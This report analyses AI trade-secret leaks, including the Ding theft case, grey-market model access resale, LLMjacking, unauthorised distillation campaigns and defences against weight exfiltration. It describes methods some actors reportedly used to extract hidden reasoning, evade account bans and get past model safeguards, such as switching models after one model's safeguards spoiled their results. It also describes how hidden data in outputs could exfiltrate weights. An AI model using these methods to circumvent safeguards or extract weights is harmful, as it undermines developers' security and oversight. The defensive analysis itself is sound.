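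Shared software can expose know-how even when its suppliers are careful. A request-routing tool handles passwords and prompts, and an experiment-tracking service may hold the hyperparameters and results of every run, including failed ones. If many laboratories install the same tool, one malicious update can reach all of them. Maintainers of an open-source tool may also learn about a developer's methods from its bug reports or contributions, though the developer has chosen to share those.

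### Hosts, consultants and investors

A cloud host can see how many accelerators a customer rents, how long a run lasts and when it fails. Its support engineers may see more, such as error logs or parts of the code. Chip vendors' engineers help customers make programs run faster, so they may learn how a developer divides a model among its chips. They could pass a technique to another customer or build it into software that every customer receives. Some hosts also compete with their customers. According to the indictment, Google trained its own models in datacentres that it partly leased to other companies, and Ding's duties included software for Google Cloud clients. His job could have taught him about several firms' needs, although the charges concerned only Google's secrets.

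Consultants usually see one problem in great detail. A specialist who has fixed one laboratory's unstable training run can explain the cause to the next client without naming the laboratory, and both may regard that knowledge as the experience the client is paying for. Contracts can forbid consultants from reusing documents, but they are much harder to apply to a hunch about what to try first.

Investors see a startup's business plans, costs and technical claims, and some bring in an expert to check the claims. They rarely need the code, but they can pass the startup's plans to another company in which they hold shares, or give a thief the money to turn stolen documents into a product.

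The indictment of Ding alleges that he granted a 7% stake in Zhisuan to a company affiliated with the startup programme MiraclePlus in return for capital. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked firms. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The sanctions are an administrative decision, not a court's finding, and even if MiraclePlus did fund Zhisuan, that wouldn't prove it knew about stolen files or received them.

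### What a year's lead is worth

Published estimates suggest that better methods multiply training efficiency by about 3 to 6 each year, with wide uncertainty. Kembery cites an estimate of a doubling every eight months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year, which is just below this range.

Suppose a developer needs $300 million of computing to train a model with last year's methods. If a year of progress makes training 3 times as efficient, the same result costs $100 million with current methods. If it makes training 6 times as efficient, the cost is $50 million. For a lead of less than a year, the cost is $300 million divided by the yearly improvement raised to the power of the lead in years. A six-month lead at the lower rate gives $300 million ÷ 3^0.5, or about $173 million.

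| Lead in methods | Cost if efficiency rises 3 times a year | Cost if efficiency rises 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $300 million |
| 3 months | $228 million | $192 million |
| 6 months | $173 million | $122 million |
| 12 months | $100 million | $50 million |

A recipient could also keep its budget at $300 million and train a model that would have cost $900 million to $1.8 billion with the older methods. It could repeat the saving on later runs until its competitors caught up. For a company with limited access to chips, being able to train a better model on the same hardware may matter more than the money saved.

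These figures probably overstate what any single leak is worth. A year of progress consists of many improvements, and nobody gets them all from one document. The developer or its rivals will also have published some of them. The recipient then has to make the improvements work on its own hardware. For example, Ding's files concerned systems built around Google's custom chips, which another company can't simply buy and install. If a recipient gets only half of a year's improvement to work, measured as a multiplier, the six-month row is a better guide. That would still save $127 million to $178 million on one run.

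Courts have trouble turning such sums into penalties. A recipient's possible saving can differ greatly from the loss the owner can prove. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range for Ding was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

### Controls and their costs

Compartments limit each method to the people who need it. Suppose that 400 people can read a method and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 33%. If only 20 people can read it, the chance is about 2%. The 0.1% rate is only illustrative, but a smaller group does lower the risk. However, compartments do little to stop leaks by people who need the method for their work. According to the indictment in the Ding case, Google had restricted the material to employees whose duties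 required it, and Ding was one of them.

They also slow research, because people can't combine ideas they don't know about and may repeat another team's failed experiments. At the rates above, falling one month behind adds about 10% to 16%, or $29 million to $48 million, to the cost of a $300 million run. A developer that put every method in a compartment could easily lose more than it protected. It makes more sense to restrict only the few methods that give a large lead and that outsiders are unlikely to discover soon.

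Supplier segregation applies the same idea outside the company. A supplier can give each customer separate staff, storage and passwords, and delete the instructions when a project ends. Storage and passwords need to be separate because separate project teams alone would not stop an attacker who controls the supplier's central systems. The developer can also have labellers work inside its own systems, or divide an order so that no supplier sees the whole recipe. A small supplier may not be able to afford these measures. Splitting orders also gives more companies part of the recipe, so a developer may do better with two well-protected suppliers than with ten cheap ones.

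Exit procedures should include closing accounts, collecting devices and reviewing recent downloads. The Ding indictment shows why the review shouldn't wait for a resignation or rely on a signed promise. Google logged file transfers, and in December 2023 it noticed an upload that Ding had made from China. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the files he had uploaded earlier. Google found those files three weeks later, 19 months after the first upload, and only after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. It would probably have found them sooner if it had searched his full history the day it noticed the upload from China.

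The new employer can help by telling recruits to bring no files and by keeping interview questions general. In *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, the American law firm Steptoe advises foreign companies to pay particular attention to new employees who may bring secrets from former employers. Clearly refusing such material also protects an honest company if the recruit turns out to have taken something.

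Trade-secret suits work much better against someone who copied documents than against someone who remembers a method. xAI's failure shows that an employee's suspicious departure is not enough to make the new employer liable. Even a plaintiff that gets past that stage has to prove that the rival used the secret, and Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes why this is difficult. A finished model seldom reveals which training method produced it, and a similar result could come from independent discovery or from training on another model's outputs. The plaintiff would need the rival's code and training records. Foreign recipients can be even harder to reach. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years.

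Courts could make such suits stronger by restricting where engineers may work, but this would seriously harm the engineers and the field. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can limit a person's new job on the grounds that it would unavoidably involve the old employer's secrets. California, where many AI companies are based, does not recognise the doctrine, according to Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted*. California's position makes some leaks harder to punish, but it also lets people leave a bad employer, start a company or take safety expertise to a laboratory that lacks it.

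Publishing a method gives it to every rival at once, but it also lets outsiders find errors and study risks, and it attracts researchers who want credit for their work. Secrecy is easiest to justify when a method gives a lead of many months. A developer gains little by keeping an idea secret if another laboratory is about to publish it.

Suspicion based on nationality is a poor substitute for any of these controls. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, but indicated that he was unlikely to throw out the espionage charges at that stage. It also reports that in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Nationality does matter under deemed-export rules, which treat some disclosures to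 foreign nationals as exports. That is a reason to check whether a particular disclosure needs a licence, but not to suspect a whole group of employees. Such broad suspicion would drive away people the laboratories need and still miss thieves of other nationalities. The warning signs in Ding's case were a year of uploads to a personal account and undeclared work for other companies, which would have justified investigating any employee.

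## Resale of model access and unauthorised distillation

A developer can distil a competitor's model by training its own model on the competitor's answers, without stealing files or hiring away engineers. If the competitor refuses to sell it access, the developer needs someone else's account. Resellers offer such accounts, mostly to people who want to write code or translate documents, and distillation campaigns use the same accounts.

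### The supply chain and what each party sees

A request can pass through several companies on its way to a model. CNAS sorts the evidence these companies might hold into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who owns and pays for the account, where the connection comes from, and how the account is used over time. One odd prompt rarely proves anything, so investigators usually need more than one kind of evidence.

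The model's developer earns API fees and subscriptions. It has all this evidence when customers connect directly, and it has good reason to look, because it would lose more by helping a competitor than it would gain in extra fees. But it sees only its own systems, so if a campaign splits its requests equally among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees an operation a third of its real size.

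Cloud providers sell their own customers access to models that other companies developed. The providers hold the evidence about these customers, and the developer may see little or none of it. Amazon's cloud business, for example, promises not to share prompts or outputs with developers. Many honest businesses want that promise, so weakening it would hurt them. Cloud providers also have less to lose from distillation than developers do, since they sell models from many companies, including Chinese ones that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

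A commercial routing service such as OpenRouter makes its money by handling as many requests as possible. Its customers can switch between models without signing up with each provider, and can keep working when one provider has an outage. The provider may see only the routing service's credentials and network address. The service knows which customer sent each request, but CNAS says it has no obligation to share that information.

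Users can also run routing software, such as LiteLLM, on their own machines, so no intermediary company has records that an investigator could request. The software doesn't hide the user's identity by itself, but it can be combined with accounts from a reseller.

Access resellers, which CNAS calls transfer stations, earn the difference between what accounts cost them and what customers pay. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. Another large reseller lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts and sets its prices to cover the losses. Resellers that forward requests can read every prompt and answer, but those that only sell login details may see very little.

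The developer at the end of the resale chain gets training data without paying experts to write it or using its own scarce chips to generate it. Other customers' traffic helps hide its requests, but the reseller can't hide the prompts from the provider, because the model has to process them in readable form to answer.

### Lawful routing, the grey market and stolen credentials

A lawful routing service that vets its customers poorly may unknowingly help a distillation campaign, but that doesn't make it an illicit reseller. It has a continuing business to protect and depends on model providers for access, so they can reasonably ask it to vet customers better.

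Grey-market resellers sell model access without the provider's consent, which often breaches a contract but does not always break criminal law. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that they pool free credits, resell unused quotas, exploit educational discounts and split one subscription among several people, with prices in China as low as 10% of the normal rate for Claude. The article relies on work by the publication ChinaTalk, which drew largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of the claims have not been independently verified. The market also includes accounts opened with stolen cards, so a buyer may not know which kind of access it is paying for.

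A seller can charge very little without breaking into anything by reselling access obtained with free credits. Researchers at the identity company Okta examined a service that advertised access at 5% to 15% of the official price, The Hacker News reports. The service said it collected bonus credits, such as the $100 that one cloud provider gave new accounts. At those prices, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the business works only if opening an account costs less than that, which is why automation matters. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described automated registration and the repeated abuse of free trials. Providers could attack this part of the market quite cheaply by giving smaller credits to unverified customers.

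Some resold access is stolen. Criminals obtain a company's cloud login or its API key, a code that identifies the paying customer, and run models at that company's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), investigators from Google and its security business Mandiant found that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day and faced total bills of up to $1 million. Often one group breaks in and another collects the stolen access and sells it to subscribers. A Google adviser quoted in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* said that criminals pay little for private accounts but will pay for corporate ones.

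In one case, an intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The stolen keys supplied a service that sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. The service would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the victim probably lost far more in those hours than the criminals earned. A company that waits for its monthly invoice will find out much too late. In several of the incidents, the intruders switched on cloud AI services that the victims had never activated. An alert for newly activated services and a hard limit on spending would have helped.

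Google's researchers have found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. That would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* puts some discounts at 70% to 90%, and Techzine reports 40% to 60% in the first large LLMjacking campaign.

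A very low price is suspicious, but an investigator can't tell from it where the access came from. The service built on free credits sold at 85% to 95% off, a bigger discount than many sellers of stolen keys offer. Rising prices are also hard to interpret. Google found that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Google points to rising demand, but bans that make working accounts scarcer would also raise prices.

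Buyers may not get the model they pay for. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites a test by CISPA, a German research centre, in which a supposed Gemini 2.5 model reached through a proxy scored 37% on medical exam questions, while the real one scored almost 84% through Google's API. Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them. A distiller that buys these logs may be training on a much weaker model's answers, and a company that sends private code through a cheap reseller may be exposing it to whoever buys the logs.

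### What the outputs are used for

CNAS describes four uses of a stronger model's outputs: making synthetic data, collecting reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading answers. These uses differ in how many outputs they require and how easily a provider can stop them.

Synthetic data consists of examples that a model has written, such as a programming task with a worked solution. It helps most where public examples are scarce, as with long sessions in which a model repairs a large program. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

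A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 3 tokens long and the working is 3,000. The student model learns by predicting each token, so the trace gives it a thousand times as many predictions to learn from. The trace also shows how the teacher divided the problem and where it identified a mistake. Providers therefore try to hide the full traces, and distillers work hard to recover them.

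Models can also clean data by removing duplicates, errors and poor explanations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu captured Claude's reasoning and sent it back through Claude to clean it for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning system over ten days. An exchange is one request and its answer, so this figure doesn't measure how many new training examples the system produced.

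Grading is useful in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem several times and training strengthens the approaches that score well. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has converted a large program to another language without breaking it takes a much more capable grader. The student doesn't copy the grader's answers, so it could find a solution that the grader can recognise as good but would not have written. Anthropic says that both Zhipu and the electronics company Xiaomi used Claude to judge outputs.

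Distillers also need realistic prompts, and their own customers supply them. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data. Some of these conversations contained names, company documents or working passwords. If the accusations are right, the customers were unwitting intermediaries, and their providers exposed their data to a foreign company without asking.

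### The campaigns that developers have reported

Nearly all the figures come from the companies whose models the campaigns targeted. The table gives Anthropic's own claims, and outsiders can't check the counts because Anthropic holds the request logs.

| Report | Developer accused | Exchanges | Period | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 |
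| June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28.8 million | Up to June 2026 | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | No figure |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
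| September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. This total excludes the 28.8 million from June, because the later Alibaba figure may include some of the same traffic. The companies can't be ranked by these figures because the periods differ too much. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of up to three months.

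Alibaba's alleged campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. At its peak it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If it used 3,500 accounts, each made about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. Anthropic says that Alibaba collected reasoning traces to train several versions of Qwen, and that it switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that competitors were buying from the same resellers.

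Anthropic accused seven developers in September but gave no totals for two of them. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' conversations. That is plausible, since a company would normally promote its own products, but finding the conversations in MiniMax's training data would be stronger evidence.

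The earlier campaigns already adapted quickly. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In a memo to a US House committee that month, OpenAI said it had seen evasion methods change in response to its new protections, and it called the business behind them a "maturing ecosystem".

Google's public account is less specific about who was responsible. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported extraction attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected this campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning traces. Techzine reports that by September, Google was describing campaigns that sometimes exceeded 100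 million prompts. These may be very different operations, so the two numbers don't give a growth rate.

Moonshot has denied the accusation against it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic holds the request logs and Moonshot knows what went into its training. Anthropic's claims deserve some weight, since a provider can observe which accounts send which requests, and its report describes specific methods and dates. But Anthropic can only infer what a developer did with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors, as some critics pointed out in February. Others called it hypocritical for a company to object to training on its outputs when AI developers routinely train on copyrighted work. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't excuse the use of stolen credit cards or false identities.

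US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, The Straits Times reports. According to a US official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. The technique is standard, and American developers also use it and sell tools for it. The dispute is about fraud, breach of contract and the scale at which model outputs are collected.

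Much of the use of American models' outputs in China is done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to generate and refine training material for smaller Qwen models. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures, and a published paper that used a few thousand answers is not comparable to a covert campaign that used millions.

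According to one person familiar with the discussions, some Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator in recent months how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their outputs. A clear answer would help honest companies in China and abroad.

### How much capability distillation transfers

The volume of data is a poor guide to how much a student model learns. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS compares this total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, the stage at which a model learns to imitate good answers. The February total is 23 to 63 times as large.

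CNAS then claims that the volume would exceed the R1 dataset "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three accused companies. An equal division gives each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times the size of the R1 dataset, or about one order of magnitude. CNAS also compares raw traffic with a finished dataset. Developers discard many examples before training, and some exchanges may have been for grading or cleaning.

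Distillation can work with little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%, before they added a method that made it think for longer. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. Still, the result suggests that a small, carefully chosen dataset can bring out a lot of ability in a student model that already has a good foundation.

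DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), provides the most useful direct comparison. DeepSeek improved the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model in two ways. One version was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and scored 47% on the same competition. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1 and scored about 73%. Distillation worked much better here than having the small model find good methods itself through reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its complete reasoning, which an unauthorised distiller often can't. The researchers also thought that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

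An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), found a much weaker effect in small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these student models competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap except on tasks that their training data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. Later student models probably did better because they started from stronger models and trained on detailed reasoning about problems with checkable answers.

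None of these experiments measures what Alibaba or Moonshot would have gained. According to CNAS, a proper test would train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also have neither the starting model nor the data. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, but so could companies concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

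CNAS argues that well-funded companies would be making a remarkable strategic error if they ran these campaigns without a benefit. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. A company might save a few months, or only the cost of hiring people to write examples. According to The Straits Times, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

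The second view fits the experiments better. Distillation can greatly improve a chosen skill in a strong student model, but somebody has to build that model first. Distillation also works best for skills the teacher already has, so a company that relies on it alone will probably stay behind. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

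A student model that is somewhat less capable than its teacher could still be more dangerous if it has no safeguards. Anthropic says it found in experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training examples contain little about those subjects. It doesn't describe the experiments in enough detail for others to check them, but the claim is plausible because better general reasoning helps with many tasks.

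### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Providers can refuse suspicious customers, block suspicious requests or make the outputs less useful for training. Anthropic uses all three. It links suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and it can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country. It has also built classifiers that separate likely extraction requests from ordinary use.

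Any classifier will sometimes flag honest people, and it can easily flag more of them than distillers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a provider should look for other evidence before closing an account. Researchers who test models are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they also send thousands of similar prompts.

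Identity checks do less damage if the provider asks for them only after a warning sign. They still shut out people without suitable documents and those with good reason not to give their name to a foreign company. Resellers can also get verified accounts by buying identities or stealing a real customer's credentials, so the checks do more to raise resellers' costs than to prevent resale.

Anthropic and Google both show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. The summary leaves out many of the intermediate steps that a student model could imitate, but this safeguard doesn't always work. Anthropic reports that one developer tried more than 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting Claude's full reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

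Hiding a model's reasoning also withholds only part of what distillers want. They can still train on its final answers or use it as a grader, which may only need to return a single score. Hiding the reasoning also harms honest users. A programmer whose AI agent deletes the wrong file can't read the full reasoning to find out why, and outside researchers can't study whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour. A provider could reduce this harm by giving vetted researchers access to complete traces under a contract.

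Some distillers tried to recover hidden reasoning by changing the conversation that came before it. Anthropic responded with preserved thinking, a feature introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. New API accounts can no longer alter the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. The restriction is narrow and probably sensible, because older accounts are exempt and anyone can still start a new conversation.

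But honest developers edit conversations too. They correct an early mistake, add a tool halfway through a task or remove old material to save money. If a program has to carry 40,000 tokens of useless error messages through 50 more requests, the customer pays full price for 2 million extra tokens unless the provider discounts repeated text. Starting a new conversation avoids this but may lose helpful reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for how many honest customers the restriction affects.

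Google mentions a more aggressive approach, real-time defences that can make a student model trained on its models' outputs perform worse. It doesn't explain how they work. If such a defence makes the answers themselves worse, a customer flagged by mistake might receive bad answers without knowing it. That is harder to justify than an open refusal, which the customer can appeal, and it would be particularly dangerous in medicine or engineering, where someone may act on the answer.

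Countermeasures at one provider can also move the problem to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, because they considered the safeguards there weaker. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

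## Limiting what a host or contractor can copy

A provider can stop a distiller by closing its accounts, but it can't stop a host that has copied the weights this way. Developers therefore look for ways to let another party run a model without giving it a copy that works elsewhere. With these methods, the developer relies on something narrower than the host's trustworthiness, such as a chip maker or a network gateway. They don't hide the model's answers, so distillation remains possible.

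### Encrypted execution and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects the weights only until the model starts running. Encrypted execution, which cloud companies sell as confidential computing, also protects them while it runs. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither the machine's operating system nor the host's administrators can read.

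Remote attestation lets a developer check from a distance that a machine has such an environment and runs the right software in it. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip. When the model server starts, the chip computes a digest, a short number that depends on every line of the loaded software, and signs it with this key. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the digest with that of the version it approved. If both checks pass, it sends the key that decrypts the weights. If an administrator has added even one line that copies the weights to a disk, the digest differs and the developer withholds the decryption key.

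The developer no longer has to trust the host's staff, but it must trust the software it approved and the chip's manufacturer. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program has a flaw. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

Physical access is a more basic problem, because the host owns the building. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's protected accelerators control who can read their memory but leave the weights in it unencrypted, since decrypting them at every use would be too slow. Someone who tapped the memory directly could bypass that control. The protection also extends no further than NVIDIA's own network between accelerators, which covers one rack at most. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fit in one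 rack, but a service that spreads its model over several racks sends data between them without this protection.

*CloakLM* puts the added delay at roughly 10% to 20% and reports that most models run without encrypted execution. Waiting 11 or 12 seconds for an answer instead of 10 seems worthwhile to protect a frontier model, though the delay may be too long for a service that has to respond instantly.

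### Weights that work only on certain chips

Hardware binding ties a model to particular chips, so that a copied file is useless elsewhere. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three degrees of it. In the mildest, described above, the weights decrypt only inside a verified environment. A stronger version uses the manufacturing differences that make every chip unique, so that the model computes correctly only on the chip it was prepared for. The most radical version builds the weights permanently into the transistors, which leaves no separate file to copy.

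*LLA* (2025) presents a version that needs only small changes to an accelerator. The developer alters the parts of the model whose failure does the most damage, so that they give the right results only on an accelerator with the matching secret key. With a wrong key, the model performs much worse. The developer has to trust the chip maker to keep the key secret and assume that a thief can't repair the model by retraining it. That assumption is less safe when the thief is a state or company with its own training cluster.

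*Tessera* (2026) keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts small blocks inside the chip just before it uses them. It is designed for small devices, such as those in vehicles and medical equipment, whose owners can open them. The researchers recovered all the weights of three small networks from an unprotected device, so the need for protection is real. But one of those networks, ResNet-18, has only about 12 million weights, so the results are weak evidence about a model with a trillion.

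A thief can still steal a chip that has the weights built into its transistors, but gets only one working model and can't copy it. The developer can't change the weights either, so it needs new chips if the model turns out to have a dangerous fault or a better one appears a few months later.

### Scrambling the memory layout

Software for running models normally stores the layers in order, in large unbroken blocks of memory. Someone who obtains a raw copy of that memory can work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model. *CloakLM*, from June 2026, describes about 300 lines of code that remove this order. The program loads the layers in a random sequence, scatters them across the accelerator's memory, and fills spare capacity on the connection to the accelerator with meaningless traffic. The authorised software keeps a map of where the layers are, so the model's answers don't change.

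The researchers tested the program on Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. The program didn't measurably slow the models' answers, but loading took about 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. In a trial theft, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but failed to rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when scrambling was used.

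Eight hours is a short test, because a thief who has the memory copy can keep working on it for months. The researchers want reconstruction to cost more than training an equivalent model, but this experiment doesn't show that it would. They also only simulated an attack on the connection, using a small classifier instead of a language model.

The program's main limitation is that it relies on the operating system, the drivers and the hypervisor (which divides a machine among customers) being secure. A cloud host often controls the hypervisor, so a dishonest administrator could read the map. Scrambling is therefore a low-overhead extra defence against other tenants and people who tap the hardware, but a poor defence against the host itself.

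### Split custody and supervised installation

Split custody means no single party holds everything needed to run the model. A developer could divide the decryption key among itself, the host and an outside trustee, and require its own part plus one other. A dishonest employee at the host then can't unlock the stored file, and the developer can refuse to unlock it again after a restart. The developer has to trust the procedure for joining the parts. Once the weights are unlocked, the copy in memory is as exposed as before, so a divided key works best with encrypted execution.

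Another way is to divide the model, with each host running some of the layers and passing its intermediate results to the next. Suppose four hosts each hold a quarter of the model and have an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year. The chance that all four leak is about 1 in 6 million, compared with 1 in 50 for a single host with the whole model. These figures are illustrative, and the leaks wouldn't be independent if the hosts used the same software or were under the same government. Sending results between sites for every token would also slow the service.

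In a supervised on-site installation, the developer's staff bring the machines to the customer, load the encrypted weights, disable unnecessary connections and seal the cabinets. The customer supplies power and cooling but gets no administrator account. The developer has to trust its installers, the seals and cameras, and the owner of the building. Security is weakest during repairs, when someone has to open a cabinet or allow remote maintenance. A government can also order the developer's staff to leave.

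Permanent supervision would be expensive. Gekker and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full time at every operating reactor, as a possible model for checking AI companies. Keeping two people at a site around the clock would take at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks. A developer might pay for that at a few government installations, but for ordinary customers, combining sealed machines with attestation and surprise visits makes more sense.

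### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It helps even after an attacker has reached the weights, because the file is too large to send out quickly under the limit.

As an illustration, a service that sends 1 billion tokens a day at 4 bytes each emits 4 GB. If an attacker could hide stolen data in all of that traffic, a 1 TB model would take 250 days to leave. If checks leave only 1% of the traffic able to hide data, the attacker gets 40 MB a day and needs 25,000 days, or about 68 years. The same calculation is much less comforting for a bigger service:

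| Tokens sent per day | Data sent per day | Time to hide 1 TB in all traffic | Time to hide 1 TB in 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 250 days | About 68 years |
| 25 billion | 100 GB | 10 days | About 2.7 years |
| 250 billion | 1 TB | 1 day | 100 days |

A transfer that takes 68 years is harmless because the model will be worthless long before the transfer finishes, but one that takes 100 days may still be worthwhile to a thief if public models are about four months behind. Researchers showed in January 2026 that a thief can also compress weights further than someone who has to run them, so limits on copying need a wide margin.

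The developer must be able to trust the gateway that counts the data, and the host shouldn't control it. All traffic must pass through the gateway, including backups and maintenance connections. The limit should apply to the combined total from all sites. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the model. A separate limit for each server might not stop this.

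The paper, which has a co-author at Anthropic, says Anthropic already uses egress limits. It also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request. An intruder inside the datacentre would then need an accomplice outside to send requests, and identity checks on customers might reveal the accomplice.

### Recomputing the model's answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, published in November 2025, describes a way to distinguish an honest answer from one with stolen data hidden in its choice of words, which an egress limit can't do. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using a pseudorandom number derived from a starting value called the seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should produce the same tokens, so an attacker who uses tokens to encode data has to pick different ones.

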